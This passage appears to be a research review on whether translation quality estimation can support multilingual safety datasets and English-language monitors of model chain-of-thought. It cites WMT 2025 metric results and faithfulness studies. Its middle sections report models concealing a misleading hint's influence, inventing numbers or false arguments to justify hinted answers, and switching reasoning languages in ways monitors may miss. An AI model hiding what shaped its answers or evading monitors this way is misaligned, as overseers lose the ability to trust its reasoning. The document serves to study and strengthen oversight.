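A useful test would be to score all 945 translations with CometKiwi and count how many of the 40 bad ones fall in the lowest-scoring tenth. Discarding a random tenth, about 95 translations, would remove four of the bad ones on average. If discarding the lowest-scoring tenth removed 30, CometKiwi would be a good screen for this dataset, but if it removed ten, three-quarters of the bad translations would remain. The same data would show whether a threshold catches the errors that change a request's meaning or mostly the ones that make it clumsy.

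### Quality estimation as a screen for safety datasets

Other researchers have used QE to remove bad translations before testing. They differ in what they score, how strictly they filter and whether native speakers check the result.

M-ALERT uses QE to choose translations as well as to remove them. Friedrich and colleagues translated each prompt with Google Translate and two other systems, and kept the version that scored highest on the largest CometKiwi model. Google Translate produced the highest-scoring version 67% of the time. They dropped a prompt if no version scored above 0.5, which removed 0.2% of the prompts, or about 30 of 15,000.

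Choosing the translation with the highest CometKiwi score will raise the average score even if the translations don't get better, because it also selects translations that CometKiwi overrates. Friedrich and colleagues therefore checked the results with a separate metric, MetricX, and with human ratings. Compared with an earlier version that used only one translation system, the average CometKiwi score rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The MetricX penalty fell only from 0.99 to 0.95 points on a 25-point scale, while the human score rose from 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1. The improvement seems to be real but small. All four target languages have plenty of data, so these results are weak evidence for a language such as Swahili.

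UbuntuGuard, the African-language test that Abdullahi and colleagues filtered at a GEMBA-MQM score of 70%, had much less reliable translations to choose from. The average scores for its conversations and policies, both of which had to pass, varied widely between languages, as did the number of examples kept:

| Language | Conversations | Policies | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 96.9% | 95.3% | 345 of 345 |
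| Swahili | 97.0% | 93.3% | 435 of 435 |
| Zulu | 96.4% | 82.9% | 318 of 344 |
| Igbo | 92.4% | 42.6% | 98 of 388 |
| Nyanja | 93.0% | 48.6% | 39 of 144 |
| Tumbuka | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0 of 261 |

The conversations scored above 90% in every language except Tumbuka, so nearly all the filtering depended on the policies. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka entirely. For the six other languages with average policy scores below 70%, they kept the individual examples that passed. This left only 39 examples in Nyanja, so one changed verdict moves a guard model's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

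The Ewe scores are the most suspect. Ewe is a low-resource language, but it had the highest policy score, and the filter removed nothing. Google Translate may handle Ewe unusually well, or the scoring LLM may be too weak in Ewe to detect the errors. None of the native speakers who helped set the threshold checked the Ewe translations.

When the policies were in English and the conversations were in an African language, guard models misclassified 41% of the Ewe examples and 19% of the Swahili ones. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the Ewe errors to the models' limited knowledge of the language. If the QE scores for Ewe are too high, mistranslated conversations could also have caused some of these errors.

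### Checking scores with native speakers and back-translation

*Who Pays More for Safety?* combined more checks. It measured how much less helpful safety training makes models, using harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The wording is crucial here too, because a request is no longer difficult if the translation loses its double meaning.

The researchers used CometKiwi and xCOMET to score GPT-4o's translations of 650 prompts in each of six languages. The two models ranked the languages differently. French was fifth on CometKiwi, at 0.786, but first on xCOMET, at 0.964. Korean was first on CometKiwi and fourth on xCOMET. An organisation deciding where translation is safe would reach different decisions depending on which ranking it used.

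Both models ranked Chinese last, but a native speaker's ratings do not support this. On 50 prompts per language, native speakers gave Chinese an average of 4.78 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and Korean 4.76. The average CometKiwi scores were 0.771 for Chinese and 0.831 for Korean, so a single threshold of 0.80 on the averages would have accepted Korean and rejected Chinese despite their nearly equal human ratings. This supports setting a separate threshold for each language.

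The researchers then tested whether the language of the responses had influenced the LLM judge. They translated Chinese, Korean and Thai responses into English with Google Translate and had the same judge compare each pair again. This is close to what a translate-then-classify monitor does, and few other experiments here translate into English. Across 2,700 comparisons, the safety-trained model's overall win rate changed only from 0.587 to 0.581. Many individual results changed between the two rounds, which had a correlation of 0.78, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

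That is a good result for a study of averages, but a monitor judges one answer at a time, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel. A change in one direction causes a miss, and a change in the other causes a false alarm. The judge compared responses for helpfulness, and its verdicts on harm might be more or less stable in translation. The researchers have QE scores for the prompts but not for these translated responses, so the experiment does not show whether low scores would identify the comparisons that changed.

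### Keeping the safety label instead of the exact meaning

Joshi and colleagues built the CultureGuard dataset on the premise that a small change in meaning does little damage to training data, as long as a harmful text stays harmful and a harmless one stays harmless. They started with an English safety dataset and adapted some examples to other cultures. They then translated everything into eight languages with Google Translate, which, unlike the LLMs they considered, did not refuse harmful text. To filter the translations, they:

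1. translated each text back into English
2. ran an English guard model on both the original and the back-translation
3. kept the example only if both received the same label

An LLM also rated each translation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and similar qualities. The threshold was set at 3.5 so that this second filter would remove as little as possible.

The label check is more directly useful to a monitor than a QE score because it tests whether translation changes the safety label. If "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car" in the back-translation, the guard model would probably change its label from unsafe to safe, and the filter would discard the example. A clumsy translation of a clear threat would pass. A translation about letting a country build nuclear weapons, instead of attacking one, might also pass, because the guard model could label both versions unsafe.

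The method also misjudges some translations. A good translation can fail because translating it back introduces a mistake, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and a bad one can pass if translating it back reverses the error. For example, a system might translate an English idiom word for word into Hindi, where it makes no sense, and then restore the idiom when translating back into English. Any text that the English guard model fails to recognise as harmful will also keep its label, however much the translation changes it.

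Adding the two filters modestly raised the finished guard model's average F1 over eight tests, from 83.1 to 84.2. This is more encouraging than the result from Kumar and colleagues, where filtering by general translation quality made one of two guard models worse. Joshi and colleagues did not test the label check and the LLM rating separately, so either could be responsible for the gain.

The gain in the average came from four tests that contribute one score each, including rises of 4.2 points on XSafety and 1.4 on MultiJail. The other four of the eight scores come from two tests that measure prompts and responses separately, CultureGuard's own and PolyGuardPrompts. One of these scores rose by 0.9 points and three fell by 0.1 to 0.6, so the average of the four hardly changed.

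XSafety, MultiJail and a third set of harmful prompts, Aya Red-teaming, evidently contain no harmless prompts outside English, because the non-English F1 scores are exactly what the catch rate would give with no false alarms. For instance, the filtered model caught 89.2% of the Arabic prompts in MultiJail, and its F1 was 94.3. A model that flags more text will therefore score higher on these tests, so the filters may have taught the guard model to recognise harm better or just made it more sensitive. A test with harmless prompts in the same languages would distinguish the two.

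A live monitor could not use the label check directly, because the check needs an English original. When a model answers in Swahili, the only English version is the translation whose accuracy is in doubt. The monitor could translate that English back into Swahili and compare verdicts on the two Swahili versions, but this would require a guard model that works well in Swahili, and such a model could classify the original answer without any translation.

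## Monitoring reasoning written in 13 languages

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can catch problems the answer does not reveal. For example, a model might plan to trick a user into handing over control of a computer, then send that user a polite, ordinary message. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. In the underlying research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that larger models or changes in training could remove this advantage.

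When a model reasons in Swahili and the monitor works in English, the monitor depends on the translation preserving what the model wrote and on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer. QE can help only with the translation.

### What makes reasoning faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process fully, so researchers test for faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they give the model a question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the result. In another test, they edit the reasoning, such as by changing a number, and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

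Hints test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, while edits test whether it relies on the reasoning it wrote. The results can differ because a model may rely on every step of its written reasoning and still not mention that a hint influenced it.

### Sixteen models and a misleading hint

*The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) reported the first large test of disclosure outside English. The researchers gave 16 models from seven families multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints named the answer, and complex hints required a short calculation to find it. When a model chose the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning honestly showed the hint's role. On average, 95.9% of these cases failed the check.

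In about two-thirds of the failures, the model mentioned the hint but made up part of the procedure to reach the hinted answer, so the models hid the hint much less often than 95.9% of the time. For example, Qwen3-32B correctly worked out that the answer to a chemistry question was A, then said it would apply the hint and invented two numbers that gave C. That reasoning contains plenty of evidence for a monitor looking for signs of outside influence.

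In another example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached A in its reasoning, dismissed the hint as nonsense and then answered C. The reasoning does not explain the answer, but a monitor that compared the two would detect the mismatch. A monitor has the least evidence of a failure when the model never mentions the hint and supports the wrong answer with altered arithmetic or false scientific claims.

Onyame and colleagues also tracked how likely each answer was as the models wrote. The hinted answer often became dominant within the first 15% of the text. Much of the reasoning after that point may therefore have justified a choice the model had already made.

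### Is language the cause?

Onyame and colleagues conclude that monitoring breaks down when the language changes and fails worst in low-resource languages. The 95.9% average cannot show this because it combines all the languages. Onyame and colleagues also describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum rate, which leaves little room for differences between languages.

The important comparison is between English and the other languages, but the text of the project page gives no English average. If English is one of the 13 and had a rate of 94%, while the other 12 averaged 96%, the overall average would be 95.8%. Language would then account for only two points. The overall average is also consistent with a much larger gap, with English at 47% and every other language at 100%, but such a gap would be hard to explain if rates are near the maximum almost everywhere.

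The rate also doesn't measure how often models follow the hint. If a model followed it on 50 of 100 English questions and 20 of 100 Swahili ones, and its reasoning was unfaithful in 96% of those cases in each language, it would give 48 unfaithful answers in English and about 19 in Swahili. The real results may contain a similar pattern, because with complex hints, models generally switched to the hinted answer less often in low-resource languages and to other wrong answers more often, probably because they failed to follow the calculation.

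Some answers will also match the hint by chance. A model guessing among four options picks the hinted one a quarter of the time, and it then has nothing to disclose because the hint did not influence it. If the rate includes every answer that matches the hint, these guesses count as unfaithful, and they will be more common in languages the model handles badly. Running the same questions without a hint in each language would show how many chance matches to expect.

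### The reply from tests with harder hints

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models mostly hid their use of a hint when the hint was simple. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. To reduce accidental matches, Dhoot kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts.

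With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Models that followed a complex hint wrote out the calculation. Dhoot also tried several other kinds of puzzle as hints, and for every combination of model and puzzle, at most 30% of the answers that followed the hint failed to mention it.

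These results support the idea that a model has to write down reasoning that is too hard to do otherwise. If so, a monitor should be able to see a harmful plan with many difficult steps, even if the model can hide a simple influence.

The contrast with the 95.9% figure may come partly from test design. In Onyame and colleagues' published examples, the complex hint leaves two values undefined, which encourages the model to make them up, whereas Dhoot's closest equivalent defines them. Dhoot's LLM judge also counts reasoning as open if it carries out the calculation, so it might well have counted Qwen's reasoning as open despite the invented numbers. The two studies may therefore have labelled similar behaviour differently.

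Dhoot did not compare languages, so the results do not show whether a model that writes out its working in English also does so in Swahili. The protection may also weaken as models improve. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply long numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

### How much the answer depends on the reasoning

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested reliance in 11 languages with school maths problems. They changed a number in the last sentence of a model's reasoning and recorded how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer. The R1 models in the table are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its R1 model:

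| Model | English | German | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 53% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 60% | 61% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 10% | 7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning in other languages than in English. This holds for the larger R1 models, but the 7B model shows almost no difference, and Qwen3-14B ignored the error in nearly every case. The researchers suspect that the Qwen3 models had already seen the problems in training.

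In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that a model can ignore a mistake in its reasoning if it can recall the relevant fact in English, but has only the reasoning to go on if it cannot recall that fact in Yoruba. They replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite and measured whether the model became less confident in its original answer. On questions about medicine, religion and general facts, confidence fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. On maths and logic questions, average reliance on the reasoning did not increase as the amount of data in a language fell.

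The evidence comes from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They produced a usable chain of thought and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, so the usable Yoruba answers may be unrepresentative. Larger models may also know more in Yoruba and rely less on their written reasoning.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have checked it least. They add that this need not conflict with Onyame and colleagues' results, because a model can depend heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out the hint that shaped it.

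For an English-language monitor, the written reasoning may matter most in the languages that are hardest to translate, where CometKiwi's scores also tend to be less reliable.

### When the model changes language

Much of the reasoning a monitor sees will not need translation, because models often reason in English whatever the language of the question. When Zhao and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to think in the question's language, it wrote 1% of its reasoning about German questions in German and almost none of its reasoning about Bengali questions in Bengali. When they wrote the first sentence of its reasoning in the question's language, the shares rose to 89% for German and 91% for Bengali, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Swahili fell from 48% to 24%.

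Some developers train models to keep to one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese reasoning, mentions that Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 were trained with a reward for this. If the reasoning stays in Japanese, a Japanese user can follow it, but an English-speaking safety team needs a translation.

A model that reasons in English can still make translation errors, because it must itself interpret the question in English. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to identify wrong answers caused by such errors. On school maths problems, the LLM attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. A monitor could therefore read fluent English reasoning about a question the user never asked. If the reasoning contained a full English version of the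 question, a QE model could compare it with the original, but Saji and colleagues did not test this.

A change of language can also be a warning sign. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, however clear it is. In one of the paper's examples, a complete German solution to an English question about a triangle scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

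Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected switch of language. They also assume that the user who wrote the prompt will be the first to check the reasoning, and will do so without a translation tool. They accept that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that mainly reason in another language. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 97% for legibility on difficult benchmarks, although DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

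The same rule would give 0 to a model that answered a Bengali question after reasoning in English, even though an English-speaking reviewer would find that reasoning easiest to check. A safety team could record the language separately and judge how clear the reasoning is to whoever will read it.

Models sometimes reason in a language that is neither English nor the language of the question. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude did some of its reasoning about Kazakh questions in Russian and could switch languages within a response. One question asked which forum posts were relevant to whether a chicken could have aspirin. Claude discussed the posts in Russian but wrote its yes-or-no verdicts in Kazakh, with Russian translations in brackets. Sapenov and Savelka noticed the switching because one of them reads both languages, and note that similar behaviour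 elsewhere could be hard to detect without such a reader.

If a monitor treats the reasoning as Kazakh because the question is in Kazakh, it could choose the wrong translation settings or give the wrong language name to a QE model that needs one, such as MetricX-25. To avoid these errors, it would have to identify the language of each passage separately.

### Accurate translations of unfaithful reasoning

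QE has no access to the computation that produced the answer, so it cannot test whether the reasoning is faithful.

For example, a model might write *Dokezo linasema jibu ni C, kwa hiyo nachagua C*, which means "The hint says the answer is C, so I choose C." If the translation is "The answer is C, so I choose C", it omits the model's admission that it used the hint, and a good QE model should lower the score. But the monitored model might also write a false chemical argument for C without mentioning the hint. An accurate translation of that argument would still deserve a high score, which could mislead a reviewer into trusting the reasoning.

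The possible benefit of QE therefore depends on how often models disclose what influenced them:

share of influences visible in English = share disclosed × share of disclosures that survive translation

If translation preserved 90% of disclosures and models disclosed only 4.1% of influences, as a strict reading of the 95.9% figure would imply, 3.7% of influences would be visible in English. Even a perfect translation check could add only 0.4 percentage points. If models instead disclosed 70%, the lowest rate consistent with Dhoot's puzzle results, 63% would be visible and a perfect check could add 7 points.

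Translation quality estimation cannot address influences that models do not disclose. Researchers can instead repeat the hint tests in each language and have native speakers read the untranslated reasoning. Onyame and colleagues recommend monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its text.

### Long, mixed and mathematical reasoning

No study appears to have tested whether QE scores identify mistranslated reasoning. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It translated 1,000 English chains of thought into other languages to train models, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because its translations of reasoning got higher QE scores than those of strong dedicated translation systems. The paper compared translators on translations out of English, so it doesn't show whether a low score would alert a monitor to a bad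 translation into English.

*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) applied a QE model to translated maths questions and found that models tended to answer the better-translated ones more accurately. The paper used other measures for the reasoning itself.

Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about translating reasoning into English, though they did not use QE. They gave R1-Qwen-14B an English maths problem along with reasoning it had written for the same problem in another language, and asked for the final answer. They then repeated the test after translating the reasoning into English with Google Translate. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the languages:

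| Language of the reasoning | Original reasoning | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 86% |
| German | 84% | 84% |
| Thai | 81% | 82% |
| Japanese | 76% | 73% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% |
| Swahili | 33% | 35% |

Translation changed accuracy by no more than four points in any of the ten languages. Most of the problems in Telugu and Swahili were already in the reasoning before translation, so a low QE score would not have explained them. However, maths problems are easy to translate because their answers depend heavily on numbers and equations, which a translator can copy. A sentence about hiding something from the user has no equations to copy, so its meaning could more easily be lost.

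The length of the reasoning is another problem. Ki and colleagues report an average of 19 steps for school maths problems and 275 for competition problems. A single score for that much text could hide a serious error, but checking every step separately would produce more false alarms. If a QE model wrongly rejects 1% of good translations, independently at each step, it will raise at least one false alarm in 17% of perfectly translated 19-step chains and 94% of 275-step chains. To reduce the 94% to 5%, the model could wrongly reject only about one step in 5,400.

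A monitor could retranslate less text by redoing only the rejected steps, though almost every long chain would still need some retranslation. Checking only the passages that the monitor flags as suspicious would take less work, but it would miss threats that the translation made look harmless.

Reasoning that mixes languages could also make QE scores less reliable. When an English sentence appears within Swahili reasoning, the correct English translation is an exact copy. QE models are trained on ratings that heavily penalise untranslated text, so they may give that copy a very low score. Equations cause the same problem. They can also make the language harder to identify, as Barua and colleagues found with short non-English texts that contained mathematical notation.

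Some of the text may be faulty before anyone translates it. Barua and colleagues classified the errors in one model's wrong answers to competition maths problems. Generation failures, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of the errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the question. A translator might shorten the repeated text, and a QE model could then flag an omission that does not matter.

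A practical system could separate these parts before using QE. It could pass English sentences straight to the monitor, use a simple program to check that numbers and equations match, and use QE only on the sentences that need translation. Testing it would require bilingual reviewers to mark translation errors in real chains of thought, including errors that remove a sign of deception or harmful intent.

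## How well quality estimation finds errors, and in which languages

No public test appears to measure how well QE finds errors in translated model answers or reasoning. The best substitute is WMT's yearly evaluation, which compares automatic scores with human ratings of ordinary translations. QE models can often distinguish good translation systems from bad ones, but they are much less reliable on single translations, which a monitor has to judge.

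### The 2025 evaluation

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs, none with English as the target. Thirteen pairs start from English, two start from Czech and one goes from Japanese into Chinese. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. The organisers used a difficulty estimator to pick hard-to-translate passages, and about 20 systems translated each one. Human annotators then rated the half of the passages on which the translations differed most. A model's answer in standard prose is probably easier to translate than most of this material.

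Two accuracy figures summarise the results:

- **Comparing translators.** This figure measures how well a scorer agrees with human annotators about which of two translation systems is better overall, and how clearly. Guessing gets about 0.5.
- **Comparing single translations.** For two translations of the same passage, the scorer is right if it puts them in the same order as the annotator, or ties them when the annotator did. Each scorer gets the benefit of whatever margin for ties suits it best.

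These are the averages over the 14 language pairs that had a reference translation:

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Comparing translators | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, simple prompt | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3, detailed prompt) | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA, 2025 version | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
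| CometKiwi, 2022 version | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that reads only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that reads only the source | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |

CometKiwi did worse on both measures than a control that isn't given the source. The results give no sign that having the source helped CometKiwi, though they don't prove that the model ignores it. Al Sahili and colleagues used CometKiwi to score translated safety tests, so their scores may partly reflect how natural the translations looked. Bell and colleagues used a larger version from 2023, which this evaluation did not include.

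Some translation systems train on scores from COMET models, the family CometKiwi belongs to, and learn to produce text that these models overrate. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have done this, CometKiwi's accuracy in comparing translators rose from 0.526 to 0.551 and MetricX-25-QE's from 0.681 to 0.747. Accuracy rose even more, from 0.572 to 0.684, for the control that receives only the translation. An organisation building a monitor should therefore avoid checking a translator with a QE model that helped train it.

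### Why single translations are harder

Averaging removes much of the noise in QE scores, but a monitor that has to accept or reject a single translated answer can't average over many passages. Suppose translator A is 5 points better than translator B on every passage, and the QE score for each translation is typically off by 20 points in a random direction. On one passage, A's translation will get the higher score only 57% of the time. Over 200 passages, the errors mostly cancel, and A gets the higher average more than 99% of the time.

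This fits how Bell and colleagues used QE, which was to estimate how well a system translates a whole language. But the WMT figures compare translators within one language pair and do not show that averages from different languages are comparable.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated that two translators' average CometKiwi scores must differ by 0.048 for an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference between them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* treated a gap of about 0.06 between its best and worst languages as too small to matter, but within a single language pair, a gap of that size would usually reflect a real difference in quality.

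The baseline for the accuracies on single translations is below 0.5. The control that reads only the source must give every translation of a passage the same score, so its 0.193 is roughly the share of pairs that annotators rated equal. A scorer that ranked translations at random and never tied them would get about half of the remaining pairs right, or 0.40. CometKiwi's 0.484 is not far above that, and Claude 4's 0.352 is below it, probably because Claude 4 gave many unequal translations the same score. The organisers' prompt asked only for a whole number from 0 to 100, which makes ties likely.

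A monitor also needs scores that are comparable across passages, which this measure doesn't test. The monitor has one translation of each answer and applies the same threshold to answers about different subjects. A scorer could rank the translations of each passage perfectly and still score a poor translation of an easy passage above a good translation of a hard one.

### The advantage of a reference

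The two best methods for scoring single translations, YiSi-1 and chrF, both need a reference translation. YiSi-1 compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference, while chrF only counts matching sequences of characters. Trained models had outperformed such simple methods in earlier years, and the organisers could not fully explain the reversal. They suggest the difficult texts, the longer passages and the wider range of languages and translation quality as possible causes.

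References also helped some of the same scorers. With a reference, TASER's accuracy on single translations rose from 0.499 to 0.549, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.524 to 0.539. But the reference has to be good. YiSi-1, chrF and three similar methods were 0.14 to 0.16 less accurate at comparing translators in language pairs where human raters rated the reference lower than in pairs with excellent references.

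A live monitor has no reference translation, but it could get another translation from a second system for comparison. One 2025 entry, Polycand-2, did something similar with two alternative translations of the same passage. It scored 0.626 and 0.506 on the two measures, better than CometKiwi but below MetricX-25-QE. Its training data also differed from CometKiwi's, so the extra translations may not explain the improvement.

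### Results by language

The averages hide large differences between languages. Each cell below gives the accuracy in comparing translators, followed by the accuracy on single translations:

| English into | CometKiwi | MetricX-25-QE | TASER, no reference | YiSi-1, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| Czech | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
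| Bhojpuri | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| Maasai | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.51 | – |

QE was not always more accurate in languages with more data. All four scorers did better in Icelandic than in Czech, although Czech has far more text. The Icelandic translations probably varied more in quality, which makes good ones easier to tell from bad ones.

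In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, CometKiwi was slightly worse than guessing at comparing translators, while TASER remained useful, so the choice of scorer can matter as much as the language. Egyptian Arabic was a special case because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, and the human raters penalised them heavily. CometKiwi's 0.14 there means that it mostly gave higher scores to the translators that people rated lower.

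For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, CometKiwi was less accurate at comparing translators than the control that reads only the source, which scored 0.55. When comparing single translations, CometKiwi, MetricX-25-QE and most other scorers got exactly 0.489. Calling every pair a tie would probably have given the same result, since annotators seem to have rated nearly half the pairs equal. Only a few LLM-based scorers did clearly better, such as Claude 4 (0.555) and GPT-4.1 (0.543).

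A separate test in the same evaluation covers African languages more fully. It has 12,768 human ratings over 11 language pairs that combine an African language with English, French or Portuguese. The ratings measure adequacy, or how much of the source's content the translation keeps, which is closer to what a monitor needs than overall quality. Most scorers' rank correlations with the ratings were below 0.4. For the pair of Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations fell to around 0.1, which is almost useless for accepting or rejecting individual translations.

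### Finding the very worst translations

A monitor might only need QE to catch disasters. Lavie and colleagues tested this by counting a translation as catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100. They then gave each scorer the threshold that produced its best F1 for finding these translations. The table includes a second human annotator for comparison:

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
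|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 77% | 45% | 51% | 45% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% |

Claude 4's 77% in Arabic is only one point above the score of a control that is not given the translation. The control probably gets its 76% by flagging everything, and if so, about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. The scorers were much more useful in Serbian, where catastrophic translations were rare and the control got only 8%.

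These figures overstate how well the automatic scorers would perform in monitoring, because the organisers chose each threshold using the human ratings. A monitor would have to set its threshold before seeing the translations. On the other hand, many of the catastrophes in Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian involved the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. When the target is English, a simple language detector can find text that the translator left in Swahili, but not a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning.

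In another test in the 2025 evaluation, some scorers gave unexpected scores to empty text. The test also included text that mixed languages. A monitor should test for both cases separately, since translators sometimes return nothing.

### Marking where the errors are

In the second part of the evaluation, scorers had to mark the error spans in each translation. Lavie and colleagues compared the marks with a human annotator's, character by character, and gave half credit when the severity was wrong. The table shows the F1 of GemSpanEval, which had the highest average, and of a second human annotator:

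| Language pair | GemSpanEval | Second human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 35% | 93% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 21% | 78% |
| English–Bhojpuri | 7% | 57% |
| English–Ukrainian | 4% | 37% |
| Czech–German | 10% | 35% |
| English–Chinese | 6% | 12% |
| English–Japanese | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 13% | 47% |

GemSpanEval's precision was 28%, the share of the text it marked that the annotator had also marked. Its recall was 11%, the share of the text in the annotator's error spans that it found. AIP, an entry that prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, had a recall of 20% but a precision of only 10%. A reviewer who relied on either system's highlights would miss most of the errors that the annotator saw.

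Annotators in Maasai often marked the entire passage as an error, and two people who do that will agree almost perfectly, so the high scores in Maasai don't mean that errors are easier to locate. In Chinese and Japanese, where translations were better and errors shorter, even the two sets of human marks overlapped little.

The human figures may also be too high. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that the same person may have supplied both sets of marks for some of these translations.

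### Different measures, different winners

Perrella and colleagues found that the ranking of these systems depends heavily on how the overlap between two sets of marks is counted. Take the mistranslated threat from earlier, "If he speaks again, wait until he goes quiet", where "wait" should be "hit him". Suppose a human marks "wait" and a QE model marks "wait until". There are at least three ways to score this:

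- **Exact match** gives no credit, because the spans differ.
- **Any overlap** gives full credit, because the spans share at least one character.
- **Partial credit** gives a precision of 4/10, since four of the ten marked characters are right, and a recall of 4/4. The F1 is 0.57.

If the model marked the whole sentence, it would still get full credit when any overlap counts as a match, but its F1 with partial credit would fall to 0.17. Perrella and colleagues confirmed this weakness by lengthening the spans that four LLMs had marked. The scores that count any overlap as a match went up, although the marks had become less precise.

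The 2025 WMT measure adds up characters, so a clumsy 40-character phrase counts ten times as much as the word "wait", even though "wait" would matter far more to a monitor.

The averaging method matters as much as overlap. Suppose three of ten translations contain one error each. Model A marks nothing. Model B marks all three errors exactly but also marks one false error in each of five good translations. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each translation and averages the results, so A scores 0.7 for leaving the seven good translations unmarked, and B scores 0.5. Micro-averaging counts the errors from all ten translations together, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.55.

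Real test sets are vulnerable to this because many of their translations have no marked errors. In the sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, the share ranged from 19% to 77%. When they deleted a random share of the errors the LLMs had found, the macro-averaged scores rose.

They then ranked 13 systems on the two language pairs from the 2025 evaluation that have MQM ratings, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. These are the ranks of five of them:

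| System | Exact match, micro | Partial credit, micro | WMT 2025 measure, micro | Partial credit, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval without references | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| AIP, second entry | 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| AutoLQA, GPT-4.1 mini version | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AutoLQA ranks last on the recommended measure, partial credit with micro-averaging, but first when the same credit is macro-averaged. It ranks first mainly because it flags very little, and its recall is under 6%. An organisation that chose its translation check from the macro-averaged ranking would pick a system that misses almost all errors.

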